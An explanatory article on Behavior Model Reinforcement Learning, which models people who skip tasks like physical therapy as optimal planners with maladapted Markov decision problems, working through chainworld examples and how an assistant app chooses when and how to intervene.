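# Modelling people as planners with maladapted Markov decision processes, and what an AI assistant should do when the model is wrong

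## What does it mean to say that a person plans with a maladapted decision problem?

People often fail to do what they say they want to do. To build software that helps, some computer scientists model such a person as a competent planner with a flawed decision problem. In this model, the person weighs effort now against benefit later and takes whichever course comes out ahead, but some of the numbers used in that comparison are badly set. For example, the person may give too little weight to a benefit that is months away.

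Physical therapy is the usual example. A patient wants an injured shoulder to heal and tells the therapist so. The therapist prescribes daily exercises. They are dull and hurt a little, no single session makes a noticeable difference, and the patient skips most of them. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) calls a task like this frictionful because it needs effort over a long time and gives little immediate reward. Its other examples are taking medication on schedule and passing an online course. The goal-behaviour gap is the difference between what such a person says they aim for and what they do. According to *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2014), a review of 112 studies, the gap is wide in matters of health.

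Nofshin and colleagues at Harvard named their approach Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning (BMRL). In BMRL, a software assistant, such as a phone app, tries to change the settings of the person's internal decision problem so that the person's own planning leads to the goal.

### The patient's problem, part by part

The internal problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of making repeated choices when results are uncertain. An MDP has five parts.

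The *states* are the situations the patient can be in. For the shoulder, they can be levels of joint strength, from the level at the first appointment up to full recovery. BMRL adds two states that the patient cannot leave: the goal (a healed shoulder) and disengagement (the patient has quit). The *actions* are what the patient can do each day, here exercise or skip. The *transition probabilities*, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The *rewards*, R(s, a), are numbers for how good or bad things feel to the patient. An exercise session has a negative reward, called the burden, and the healed shoulder has a large positive one. The *discount factor*, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 by which the patient multiplies a reward for each step of delay, so a patient with a low γ is short-sighted.

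*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the Markov assumption as the claim that the current state and action contain all the information needed to predict the next state and reward. If the patient's state includes joint strength but not last night's bad sleep, the model assumes that knowing about the sleep wouldn't improve the prediction. A poor choice of states breaks the assumption, and it is easy to choose poorly when modelling people.

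A *policy* is a rule that says which action the patient takes in each state. "Always skip" is a policy, and so is "exercise once the joint is past halfway". The *value* of a policy, starting from state s, is the sum of all the rewards to come, each shrunk by its delay:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is today's reward, r₁ tomorrow's, and E means the average over everything that chance might do. The best policy is the one with the highest value from every state. Its value obeys the Bellman equation:

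V∗(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) ]

In words, the value of the patient's state today is the value of the better of the two actions. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the patient's state tomorrow. A patient who plans optimally always takes the action with the higher value.

Whether a patient exercises can depend on γ alone. In *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shin, Swaroop and colleagues (2023) simulated patients with a burden of −1 per session, a goal worth 10 and quitting worth 0. Suppose such a patient is three sessions away from a healed shoulder and, for simplicity, that every session is sure to bring one step of progress. With γ = 0.9, the value Shin and colleagues give to a far-sighted user, the total burden is −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71 and the goal is worth 0.729 × 10 = 7.29. Exercising is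 worth 4.58 and skipping is worth 0, so the patient exercises. With γ = 0.1, the value for their short-sighted user, the total burden is −1.11 and the goal is worth only 0.01. Exercising is then worth −1.10, so the patient skips.

### When the best plan misses the goal

The short-sighted patient calculates correctly, because skipping is the right answer given those numbers. Nofshin and colleagues call this kind of internal decision problem a *maladapted MDP*, meaning that its optimal policy does not reach the person's stated goal.

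Whether a parameter is maladapted depends on the other parameters and the task. If the exercises were painless, the patient with γ = 0.1 would do them, because the discounted goal would still be worth 0.01. A far-sighted patient with γ = 0.9 who feels each session as −4 would skip them, because the discounted burden of 10.84 outweighs the discounted goal of 7.29. So calling a person's MDP maladapted goes beyond describing a trait such as a low discount factor, because it also makes a claim about how that trait fits the task, judged against something the person has said.

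Almost any behaviour is optimal for *some* MDP if you can choose the rewards freely. A person who stares at a wall all day is optimal for an MDP that rewards wall-staring. Calling the patient an optimal planner therefore explains nothing by itself. The description becomes useful when the model has a fixed shape with few parameters, when the goal comes from outside the model, and when changing a parameter changes what the person does. The last condition matters most to an assistant. An app might try to raise γ at the moment of decision by asking the patient to imagine that the shoulder has already healed, which psychologists call episodic future thinking. Or it might offer a badge for each session to offset the burden. If the diagnosis is right, the matching remedy should work better than the other one.

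The two papers differ in which parts of the MDP can be maladapted. Shin and colleagues let the patient be wrong about the probabilities. Their "underconfident" user, for example, believes that a session has a 0.1 chance of bringing progress when the true chance is 0.6. Nofshin and colleagues assume that the patient perceives the states, actions and probabilities correctly, and let only the rewards and the discount factor vary from person to person. They regard this restriction as a simplification that later work could remove.

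BMRL calls the person "boundedly rational" in an unusual sense, since the phrase usually refers to limits on thinking. *Computational Psychiatry for Computers* (Schulz and Dayan, 2020), for example, starts from the fact that perfect decisions in a complicated world take far too much computation, so every real decision-maker uses shortcuts. The person in BMRL subconsciously knows their own MDP and solves it exactly every time, but lacks control over its settings. Nofshin and colleagues give two reasons for this. The person may not be conscious of the fault, and so cannot work on it. Or they may know it well and still struggle to change it, like a patient who can explain why the exercises matter but doesn't do them.

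Outside help could do for both patients what they cannot do alone. BMRL treats the two alike, but they might need different help. Pointing out the fault may be enough for the first patient, but the second has already heard about it.

Treating a person as a planner with a maladapted decision problem is better understood as a modelling choice that lets an assistant trace a skipped session to a parameter it might be able to change. As a literal description of a mind it would be odd, because the person would plan flawlessly but be unable to correct the inputs to their planning.

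### Other explanations of the same lapse

Suppose the patient skips again today. Wrong parameters are one explanation. There are at least two others, and they call for different responses.

The patient may have good parameters and still plan badly with them. Suppose the far-sighted patient, with γ = 0.9 and a burden of −1, looks only two sessions ahead. They count −1 − 0.9 for the sessions and nothing for a healed shoulder, because the shoulder heals after the third session, so they skip. This patient cares enough about the future but has not looked far enough into it. A calendar showing the whole course of treatment might help more than trying to make them value the future more. Nofshin and colleagues say they did not consider this kind of short-horizon planning.

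Chess is a cleaner example of the same fault. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) models the game as an MDP with γ = 1, so neither the player nor the assistant discounts future rewards. Both want to win, and the assistant may overrule the human player on a limited number of moves. The fault lies in the player's choice of moves, so the assistant can correct it by substituting a better move, without changing the player's goal or discount factor.

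Habit also belongs under this heading. Story and colleagues argue that many unhealthy acts begin with a person weighing now against later but become automatic through repetition. A cue can then set off the old behaviour even after the person's goals have changed. Someone who sits down on the sofa at six every evening may not be solving any decision problem at that moment. BMRL also assumes that the person already knows their MDP, which leaves out people who are still learning how to act well. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how an observer could work out what such a learner wants from choices that are poor at first and improve. It proves that a method works for some kinds of learner and that no such guarantee is possible in other settings.

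The remaining explanation is that the patient no longer holds the goal. Perhaps they have found that they can live with a stiff shoulder and would rather spend the half hour on something else, but do not want to tell the therapist. In that case, they have not lapsed. The same problem occurs in psychotherapy. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* lists, among the common reasons why therapy fails, that patients skip the "homework" they agreed to and that they disagree with the therapist's account of what is wrong. To an observer, a patient who disagrees can look like one who is just skipping the homework.

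In an MDP, a patient who has given up the goal of healing their shoulder has a low reward on the healed shoulder. So does a patient who still wants it healed but whose internal problem gives it too little weight. The MDP can't distinguish the two, so anyone who calls the low reward a fault is relying on something else, normally the person's word, and whether that should settle the matter is a separate question. Nofshin and colleagues say that BMRL is only for people who already have a long-term goal, and that the assistant must not change that goal. This is a sensible rule for using the framework, but it doesn't tell an assistant whether the person still has the goal.

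So BMRL excludes both rival explanations without evidence about the particular patient. It rules out poor planning by assumption, and the abandoned goal by a rule about who should use the method. Wrongly excluding the abandoned goal is the worse mistake, because raising γ in a patient who has decided against the exercises pressures them to do something they do not want, while raising it in a patient who plans only two steps ahead just wastes an intervention.

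### Where the idea came from

The distinction between a bad problem and bad problem-solving comes from psychiatry and is older than BMRL. Neuroscientists had used reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how to act well in an MDP by trial and error, to describe how dopamine neurons fire. Psychiatrists then borrowed the models to describe disorders of decision making. *Decision-Theoretic Psychiatry*, an article in the journal *Clinical Psychological Science*, distinguishes failures in how a person frames a task, failures in the mental processes that solve it, and failures that stem from the person's past experience of the environment. Schulz and Dayan call these the wrong problem, the wrong solution and the wrong environment. A maladapted MDP is a wrong problem, while the patient who looks only two sessions ahead has a wrong solution.

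A parameter could become maladapted because the person learned it in a different environment. Schulz and Dayan describe a child who grows up where promised rewards often fail to arrive, so taking immediate rewards is sensible. If the child then moves to a stable home but keeps taking immediate rewards, they may never find out that promised rewards now arrive. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* (Story, Moutoussis and Dolan, 2016) proposes, similarly, that people discount the future because waiting means giving up other opportunities, or because a delayed reward may never come. On either account, a low γ reflects something the person has learned or believes about the world. If so, an assistant that tries to adjust γ directly is treating a symptom, and making the patient's environment more reliable might help them more than improving the app.

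Computer scientists came to this subject by trying to infer what people want from what they do. Most methods assumed that people choose well, apart from random mistakes. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) objected that human errors are systematic, and that a method which ignores this will draw false conclusions. Such a method would infer that someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit wants to smoke. Evans and colleagues therefore included false beliefs and a changing bias toward immediate rewards in their model of the planner, and inferred these together with the person's preferences.

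Evans and colleagues tested a model that allowed for temptation on a simulated person choosing lunch. The person sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. In one experiment the person ended up with donuts twice and reached the café once. Counting choices gives a preference for donuts, but the model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the 50 human judges who saw the same episodes also thought so. The margin of error is 7 points, so the judges' result is consistent with an even split. If people simply counted choices, however, one would expect a near-unanimous vote for donuts.

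Evans and colleagues wanted to infer people's preferences despite their biases. Shin and colleagues asked what an app should do if it already knows how a user's decision making is impaired. Nofshin and colleagues then dropped the assumption that the app already knows this. (Nofshin previously published as Shin.) Their assistant has to learn the person's parameters while helping, from tens to hundreds of interactions, before the person gives up and deletes the app. To make this feasible, they gave it a very simple model of a person, the chainworld, in which the states form a single line from the start to the goal. The assistant also solves its own MDP, in which the person is part of the environment.

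*Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning* (Nofshin, 2025), a summary of the programme, reported that a study of whether BMRL improves people's behaviour in language learning was still going on. The published results of the framework itself come from simulated people, whose decision problems the researchers wrote. The assistant has no such specification for a real patient, so it has to guess, and it can be wrong about the parameters, how the patient plans, or whether the patient still wants the shoulder healed. This raises the questions of where the model of the person is likely to be wrong and what the assistant should do differently because of it.

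## How do wrong parameters make a person give up on a goal?

Nofshin and colleagues use a chainworld, a single line of states from the start to the goal. They kept it small enough that a little algebra gives the exact point where the person stops trying. Changing a parameter can move that point.

### The chainworld

The states run from 0, the patient's condition at the first appointment, to N, the healed shoulder, and a patient who disengages leaves the chain. Exercising moves the patient one state forward with probability p and otherwise leaves them where they are. If they skip, they move back one state with probability ℓ, quit for good with probability q, or stay where they are. A patient in state 0 has no progress to lose, and their chance of quitting, q₀, is at least as high as q. Otherwise, the probabilities are the same in every state.

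There are four rewards:

- The burden, B, is negative, and the patient feels it at every session.
- The loss, L, is also negative, and the patient feels it whenever they slip back.
- The goal reward, G, is positive and comes once, on arrival.
- The quitting reward, D, is positive and also comes once.

The reward for quitting can be positive because giving up physical therapy, for example, has benefits such as free evenings. Shin and colleagues, whose earlier model did not include relapse, let this reward be positive or negative.

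The discount factor γ brings the total to nine parameters per patient. In the chainworld, a patient who exercises may stall, but only a patient who skips exercise can slip back or quit.

### What pursuing and quitting are worth

Nofshin and colleagues show that the patient only has to compare two plans: exercise every day from now on, or skip every day from now on. With m steps left to the goal, exercising is worth

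V(pursue) = G cᵐ + B (1 − cᵐ) / (1 − γ), where c = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

The discount on one step of progress is c. It equals γ if every session works (p = 1) and is smaller if some sessions fail, because a step then takes longer than a day on average. The first term is the goal reward, multiplied by c for each remaining step. In the second term, (1 − cᵐ) / (1 − γ) is the expected number of sessions still to do, with later sessions counting for less. Multiplying this number by B gives the total burden as the patient sees it today.

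Skipping is more complicated because the patient can slide backwards before quitting. For a patient n steps from the start, it is worth

V(quit) = S eⁿ + K (1 − eⁿ), where

- e = γℓ / (1 − γ(1 − q − ℓ)),
- S = γq₀D / (1 − γ(1 − q₀)),
- K = (γqD + ℓL) / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

S is the value of skipping for a patient who is back at the start. K is the value skipping would have on a chain so long that the patient never got back to the start. K combines the reward for quitting with the pain of losing progress. The weight eⁿ is the chance, discounted for delay, that the patient slides all the way back before quitting.

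Patient A has a goal reward of 10, a burden of −1 per session, a quitting reward of 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.5. Exercising always brings a step of progress, and skipping always leads to quitting. Quitting is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from anywhere on the chain. Three steps from the goal, the healed shoulder is worth 0.125 × 10 = 1.25 and the discounted burden of the sessions is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so pursuing the goal is worth 1.25 − 1.75 = −0.5.

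| Steps left | Pursuing | Quitting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

Patient A keeps exercising when two steps from the goal but gives up when three steps away. The *human threshold*, as Nofshin and colleagues call it, is the state closest to the goal in which the patient skips exercise. The patient also skips in every state farther from the goal, and exercises unaided in every state closer to it. Patient A's threshold is the state three steps from the goal.

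There can only be one such point, because once pursuing is worth more than quitting, it remains so at every later step. The value of pursuing rises with each step toward the goal, since less burden remains and the reward is nearer. The value of quitting never rises along the chain, because a patient who has made progress has more to lose and is no more likely to quit on a given day than one at the start.

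The possibility of relapse can keep a patient going even when the exercises don't seem worth doing. Suppose patient A has made one step of progress on a four-step chain. Skipping a day now brings a 0.5 chance of slipping back, which feels like −1, and only a 0.1 chance of quitting. Pursuing the goal is still worth −0.5, but skipping is worth about −0.53, so the patient exercises. At the start of the chain they would skip, because they would have no progress to lose.

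### Four faults with the same result

The next table changes one of patient A's parameters at a time. Each change alone makes the patient quit two steps from the goal, a point where patient A keeps going with the original parameters.

| Patient | Pursuing, one step left | Pursuing, two steps left | Quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| More short-sighted (γ = 0.3) | 2.0 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
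| Feels more burden (B = −2) | 3.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Values the goal less (G = 5) | 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Doubts the exercises (believes p = 0.5) | 2.0 | −0.67 | 0.5 |

**The discount factor.** Psychologists study this under the name *temporal discounting*. Lowering γ shrinks both the value of the goal and the burden of later sessions, but the goal loses most because it always comes last. When the goal is two steps away, lowering γ from 0.5 to 0.3 cuts its discounted value from 2.5 to 0.9 and the burden only from 1.5 to 1.3. There is some evidence that discounting matters outside the laboratory. In *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, Zhang and Ma (2024) found that students who discounted delayed money more steeply did their required coursework later, though the correlation was only 0.28.

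Short-sightedness can't explain every refusal. Shin and colleagues point out that γ can't go above 1, so a patient far enough from the goal may quit even if they don't discount future rewards at all. With γ = 1, patient A would compare 10 minus the number of sessions left with a quitting reward of 1. They would refuse any course of nine sessions or more because the total burden is too large for what the goal is worth to them.

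Psychologists and neuroscientists call the **burden** *effort cost*, and usually treat effort as reducing the value of the reward it earns. The chainworld keeps the burden the same in every session. Pisauro, Pollicino and colleagues (2026), in *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline*, give a reason to doubt that it is constant. Their participants had eight trials to reach a goal by squeezing a hand grip. On each trial they chose between a lighter squeeze that earned more coins and a harder one that earned fewer coins but made more progress. They chose the harder squeeze more often when more work remained per trial left, although the same people avoided effort in a comparison task without a goal.

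Pisauro and colleagues conclude that deadline pressure makes people seek effort they would otherwise avoid. The choices alone do not establish this, since a planner with a fixed dislike of effort would also squeeze harder when only hard squeezes could reach the goal in time. But the experiment does show that the chainworld is missing something. It does not represent deadlines, so it cannot distinguish a patient who has to be fit for a tournament in six weeks from one with no date in mind.

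The chainworld also applies one discount factor to both effort and reward. According to *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, how steeply a person discounts effort relative to reward predicts procrastination. If delay makes the effort seem smaller faster than it does the reward, exercising tomorrow always looks better than exercising today, so every day the patient sincerely plans to start tomorrow, which a chainworld patient never does. The paper acknowledges that its sample may have been too small, so the mechanism is plausible but needs more testing.

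**The felt value of the goal.** *Expectancy-value* models of motivation hold that effort depends on how much a person values a goal and how likely they think they are to reach it. G represents the value. Raising G helps less when γ is low. For patient A to go on, the goal must be worth more than 3 from one step away, more than 8 from two, more than 18 from three and more than 38 from four. The required value more than doubles with each step, so a very short-sighted patient facing a long course would need to value the healed shoulder implausibly highly.

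G may not be independent of the other parameters either. *Forcing your luck*, a paper on goal pursuit in games of chance, suggests that a goal becomes more valuable to people as they invest in it, whereas the model keeps G constant across sessions. People may also expect a more valuable goal to take more effort. In an experiment in *A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more effortful actions*, participants saw a payment of between €0.01 and €5 and then estimated how much energy a running route would take. If doubling G also doubled the burden, patient A would still quit three steps from the goal, because the value of pursuing it would fall from −0.5 to −1.0.

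A person may give up on a goal because they underestimate how often effort works. A patient who wrongly thinks that only half the sessions bring progress expects to need twice as many as if every session did, and to wait longer for the goal. Two steps from the goal, this cuts the discounted value of the goal from 2.5 to 1.1 and raises the discounted burden from 1.5 to 1.8, so the burden now outweighs the goal. The belief is hard for the patient to correct, because a patient who quits never finds out that the exercises would have worked.

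Ankile, Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering User Types*, link this parameter to *self-efficacy*, a person's belief that they are capable of a task. The match is loose because p reflects whether a patient expects a session to bring progress. They may doubt this because they doubt they can do the exercises, or because they are sure they can do them but doubt that exercises heal shoulders. Other work in psychology supports the idea that this expectation drives effort. *Perceived Impact as the Underpinning Mechanism of the End-Spurt and U-Shape Pacing Patterns* explains changes in effort over a task by how much difference people think their next step will make.

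The 2024 version of BMRL allows only the rewards and the discount factor to be wrong, so it cannot represent the doubtful patient. A year earlier, Ankile and colleagues, from the same Harvard group, modelled users who perceive rewards correctly but can be wrong about the probabilities. These users can also have a low discount factor, which is the only parameter that can be wrong in both versions.

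These restrictions reduce the number of unknowns, but they also limit what an assistant can conclude. If a patient skips exercises because they doubt the exercises work, an assistant that rules out false beliefs must attribute the skipping to short-sightedness or to the rewards. It might then offer badges to a patient who needed to see a chart of their progress.

### The goal gradient

In the chainworld, the value of exercising relative to quitting rises with every step. For patient A, exercising is worth 1.0 less than quitting with three steps left, 0.5 more with two, and 3.5 more with one. In 1932 the behaviourist Clark Hull proposed a similar pattern, the *goal-gradient hypothesis*, which holds that the tendency to approach a goal increases as the goal gets nearer. Hull then timed rats in a straight runway and found that they ran faster the closer they came to the food.

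Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006), in *The Goal-Gradient Hypothesis Resurrected*, looked for the same thing in people buying coffee. A campus café gave customers a card that earned a free coffee after ten purchases. On 949 completed cards, the gap between purchases shrank by 20 per cent from the first to the last. Customers who started a second card slowed down and then sped up again, which is hard to explain by a growing coffee habit. Customers whose cards earned nothing slowed down over time.

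Patient A would not behave quite like this, because the chainworld patient either exercises or doesn't. But if a patient sometimes chooses the worse option, and does so less often when the other is much better, the growing difference between the options would make exercise steadily more frequent. So the chainworld fits the basic finding through ordinary discounting and the shrinking amount of work left.

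Another of the café experiments doesn't fit the chainworld model. Kivetz and colleagues gave some of 108 customers a ten-stamp card and the others a twelve-stamp card with two stamps already on it, so everyone needed ten more coffees. Customers with the ordinary card took 15.6 days on average to fill it, and those with the head start took 12.7. In a chainworld both groups start ten steps from the goal, so discounting predicts that they will buy at the same pace. Kivetz and colleagues concluded that people respond to the share of the distance that remains, which was all of it for customers with the ordinary card and five sixths for those with the head start. The difference only just reached statistical significance, so its size is uncertain.

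One could defend the chainworld by letting its states represent how far along the patient *feels*. The state would then depend on how the app draws its progress bar, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that patients perceive their state correctly.

People also need to know how close they are to a goal for that closeness to motivate them. In *Increased attention towards progress information near a goal state* (Devine, Dong and colleagues, 2025), 81 people repeatedly picked the odd shape out of three until they had enough correct answers. Their performance rose sharply near the end of a block, but only when a progress bar showed how much was left. Shoulder patients have no such display, so a patient who can't feel the difference between one level of joint strength and the next may get little of the extra motivation that the chainworld gives them.

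Motivation also does not always rise as people near a goal. *Stuck in the Middle* reports that it can be high at both ends of a task and lowest about halfway, depending on whether people measure their progress from the start or from the finish. In a mental-effort task described in *Make or break*, participants sped up for about two trials and then slowed as they neared the goal, possibly because they were tired. No setting of the nine parameters produces either pattern, because the difference between pursuing and quitting can only grow along the chain.

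People who start and then stop are the hardest case for the chainworld. Kivetz and colleagues bought back 73 unfinished cards and found that their owners, unlike the customers who finished, had not sped up as they collected stamps. These dropouts are the café's closest equivalent to the patients BMRL is meant to help. But a chainworld patient with fixed parameters who starts exercising unaided will always finish. If exercising is worth it today, it will be worth it from every later state, and exercise never moves the patient backwards.

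*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) analyses a planner who gives up halfway because they count today's effort in full but multiply all later effort and rewards by a fixed fraction, here one half. Suppose a task takes 1 unit of effort on the first day and 4 on the second, and brings a reward worth 7 on the third. On the first day, the whole task seems to take 1 + 2 = 3 units of effort for a reward of 3.5, so the planner starts. On the second day, the remaining part takes the full 4 units and the reward still seems worth only 3.5, so the planner quits, having spent 1 unit of effort without getting the reward.

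To explain why a physical therapy patient exercised for two weeks and then stopped, an assistant using the chainworld has to assume that something changed, for example that the sessions began to hurt more or that a therapist stopped helping. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* can explain the same behaviour without any change in the patient's parameters.

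## How does an assistant plan with such a model?

If an assistant can change a patient's parameters, it can move the point on the chain where the patient gives up. The assistant solves its own MDP to decide when this is worth doing.

### The assistant's own decision problem

Before each session, the assistant observes how far along the chain the patient is and whether they exercised last time. It then takes one of three actions: it acts on the discount factor, acts on the burden, or does nothing.

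The designer chooses the assistant's rewards. In the experiments of Nofshin and colleagues, the assistant received 1 when the person reached the goal, −50 when they quit, −1 for a step with an intervention and −0.5 for any other step. Its discount factor was 0.99. Intervening therefore reduced the reward for a step by only 0.5, and after discounting, the penalties for intervening every day for two months added up to less than the penalty for the person quitting.

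With the same model of the person, a designer who regards messages as a serious nuisance would choose different reward values and get an assistant that sends fewer of them. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, subtracted 0.1 for an intervention and only 1 for a failure. The earlier app of Shin and colleagues gained 1 whenever the user exercised and lost 1 whenever they didn't, with no penalty for intervening.

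The assistant also has to predict what follows from its actions. If it makes intervention i when the patient is in state s, the probability that the patient takes action a and then moves to state s′ is

π(a | s, i) × P(s′ | s, a).

The left factor is the patient's policy after the intervention. The right factor is the environment, here how the shoulder responds to exercise or rest. The intervention appears only in the patient's policy because the app can affect the shoulder only through what the patient chooses to do.

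Including the patient's policy also makes the assistant plan for what the patient will do afterwards. The chess study *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* explains that this matters because a move that is best for a perfect player can lead to a position the actual player can't handle. Similarly, getting a patient through one session achieves little if they will quit before the next and the assistant can't prevent it.

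### What the interventions are in practice

Besides asking the patient to imagine the healed shoulder, an app could try to raise γ by reminding them that therapy will let them return to a favourite sport, as Moore and colleagues suggest. Shin and colleagues suggest hidden-zero framing, which states the later consequence of each option. For example, the app could tell the patient that skipping today's exercises means losing mobility and doing them means regaining it.

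To reduce the burden, the app could send an encouraging message or pay cash instead of awarding a badge. Nofshin and colleagues leave the choice to experts in the field. An implementation intention, a plan that ties the exercises to a cue such as finishing breakfast, could also make starting take less effort. Shin and colleagues also list two kinds of intervention that the three-action assistant lacks. A streak counter makes quitting less attractive because the patient would lose the streak, and a progress graph can strengthen the patient's belief that the exercises work.

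Matching a message to a parameter involves some guesswork. A reminder about tennis might make the patient more far-sighted, or it might make a healed shoulder seem more valuable. Shin and colleagues left out interventions on the goal's value because they considered them similar to interventions on γ.

BMRL assumes that each intervention lasts only one step. If imagining the healed shoulder raises γ to 0.7 before today's session, γ is back at 0.5 tomorrow. Shin and colleagues justify this by saying that the strongest detectable effect of an app's intervention tends to be immediate and short-lived. The assumption also simplifies planning, because the assistant doesn't have to track the lingering effects of earlier messages.

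### Helping patient A

Patient A, with a γ of 0.5 and a burden of −1, quits three steps from the goal. Suppose the assistant can either raise γ to 0.7 or cut the burden to −0.3. The table shows what pursuing the goal is then worth to the patient. Quitting is worth 0.5, or 0.7 if the assistant raises γ, because the reward for quitting also comes a step later.

| Steps left | Pursuing, no help | Pursuing, γ = 0.7 | Pursuing, burden −0.3 | Assistant's best action |
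|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.7 | Nothing |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.05 | Nothing |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1.24 | 0.725 | Either intervention |
| 4 | −1.25 | −0.13 | 0.06 | Nothing |

When the patient is three steps from the goal and would otherwise quit, a single message delivering either intervention makes exercising the better option. After that session, the patient is two steps away. Their parameters return to normal, but pursuing the goal is now worth 1.0 without help, so they finish the course alone and their shoulder heals.

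If patient A's course is four sessions long, neither intervention alone is strong enough on the first day, so the assistant stays silent and the patient quits. One message in the second session would have been enough to get them to the end. Using both interventions on the first day would work, since pursuing would then be worth 1.64 against 0.7 for quitting. A therapist could also solve the problem by supervising the first session.

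The burden figures depend on what the patient expects. Nofshin and colleagues calculate the effect as if the burden were lower at every remaining session, though the intervention lasts for only one. Suppose patient A knows that the badge lowers the burden only today. Three steps from the goal, today's session has a burden of 0.3 and tomorrow's position is worth 0.5 × 1.0, so exercising is worth 0.2. Quitting is worth 0.5, so the patient skips the session. A one-off badge would have to more than cancel today's burden to make exercising the better choice. The intervention on γ doesn't have this weakness, because the patient weighs the whole future with today's discount factor.

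### Beyond help, worth helping, no help needed

Nofshin and colleagues prove that the assistant's best policy has the same shape for every chainworld, and call it a three-window policy. Far from the goal, the assistant does nothing because it cannot help the person. In the middle, it intervenes at every step. Close to the goal, it does nothing because the person needs no help. Any of these windows can be empty.

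Their Theorem 5.4 gives the boundaries. Let n be the number of steps the person has made from the start. The person's threshold is t₀ without help, t_γ if the assistant acts on the discount factor and t_b if it acts on the burden. The assistant has a threshold too, t_AI, which depends on what interventions cost. Its best action is then to

- do nothing if n > t₀,
- act on the discount factor if n ≤ t₀ and n is greater than both t_γ and t_AI,
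- act on the burden if n ≤ t₀ and n is greater than both t_b and t_AI,
- do nothing in all other cases.

If both interventions would work, the assistant picks the one with the smaller penalty. On a four-step chain, patient A has t₀ = 1 and t_γ = t_b = 0, so the assistant intervenes only at n = 1, three steps from the goal.

The proof relies on the assistant incurring a penalty for each intervention. If the person would exercise anyway, or would skip even with help, intervening incurs the penalty without changing what the person does. Between these two cases, the person exercises only with help. If the assistant helped at one step and stopped at the next, it would incur the penalty and the person would still stop exercising. It should therefore help until the person can continue alone, or not help at all.

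The assistant's threshold determines which of these is better. Suppose the intervention is a phone call from a coach. Each call subtracts 4 from the assistant's reward, a healed shoulder adds 10, and a lost patient adds 0. Ignoring the assistant's discounting, helping a patient who needs two calls is worth 10 − 8 = 2. Helping one who needs three is worth 10 − 12 = −2, so the assistant doesn't intervene.

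Nofshin and colleagues say that an assistant whose interventions carry a high penalty waits until the person is closer to the goal. In a chainworld, waiting is futile because a person who skips never gets closer. The assistant may therefore stay silent either because nothing would work or because something would work but, under the designer's numbers, the penalty outweighs the benefit. The formula in the proof also overstates the total penalty, because it counts an intervention at every remaining step, including those near the goal where the person needs none.

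The best intervention does not always target the faulty parameter. Nofshin and colleagues give the example of two people on a five-step chain who are both extremely short-sighted, with γ = 0.1. One feels a burden of −2, and the assistant can help only at the last step, by raising γ. The other feels a burden of −0.3 and needs no help at the last step. For this person, the assistant should reduce the burden at the first two steps, even though it is already small. At the next two steps, it can either reduce the burden or raise γ.

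Shin and colleagues explain that γ and the believed chance of progress have an upper limit, while the burden can keep falling until it becomes a pleasure. Ten steps from the goal, patient A would quit even if the exercises took no effort, because the healed shoulder would be worth only 0.01 to them. But if each session were enjoyable enough to be worth 0.3, exercising would be worth 0.61, compared with 0.5 for quitting, and almost all of that 0.61 would come from enjoying the sessions.

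In the simulations, the app adjusted the burden or the reward for quitting when users were far from the goal, and γ or their believed chance of progress when they were close to it. For users who were overconfident about the exercises, the app raised γ near the goal. It did not correct their overconfidence, because the overconfidence kept them exercising.

This weakens the idea that the assistant works by diagnosing a fault and repairing it. The assistant looks for the easiest change that will keep the person going. If a designer wants it to prefer repairing the fault, for example because an accurate belief is worth having in itself, the designer has to include that preference in its rewards.

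### Learning a person's parameters

A real assistant does not know the person's parameters at first and has to learn them while making decisions. *Statistical Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two families of methods for this. Model-based methods estimate how the environment responds to each action and then plan with that estimate. Model-free methods learn which actions lead to more reward in each state without estimating how the environment responds.

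BMRL with a chainworld is a model-based method with a very small model. The assistant records the person's progress and actions, along with its own interventions. It draws many candidate people at random, each with a full set of chainworld parameters, an effect for each of the two interventions and a noise level. For each candidate, it solves the candidate's decision problem and calculates how probable the record would be if the candidate were the real person. It keeps the candidate that makes the record most probable and plans for it.

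For example, suppose patient A skips without help, three steps from the goal. One candidate has patient A's true parameters, and another differs only in having γ = 0.9, which makes it more far-sighted. For the true candidate, skipping is worth 1.0 more than exercising, so with a noise level of 0.2 it would skip with a probability of 0.993. For the far-sighted candidate, exercising is worth 3.68 more than skipping, so it would skip with a probability of about one in a hundred million, and a single skipped session nearly rules it out.

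The noise level is needed because people don't follow any plan exactly. Without it, one unexpected skip would give an otherwise good candidate a probability of zero. Shin and colleagues had already allowed for a user who decides to exercise but gets an urgent phone call, which the app can't distinguish from an ordinary skip.

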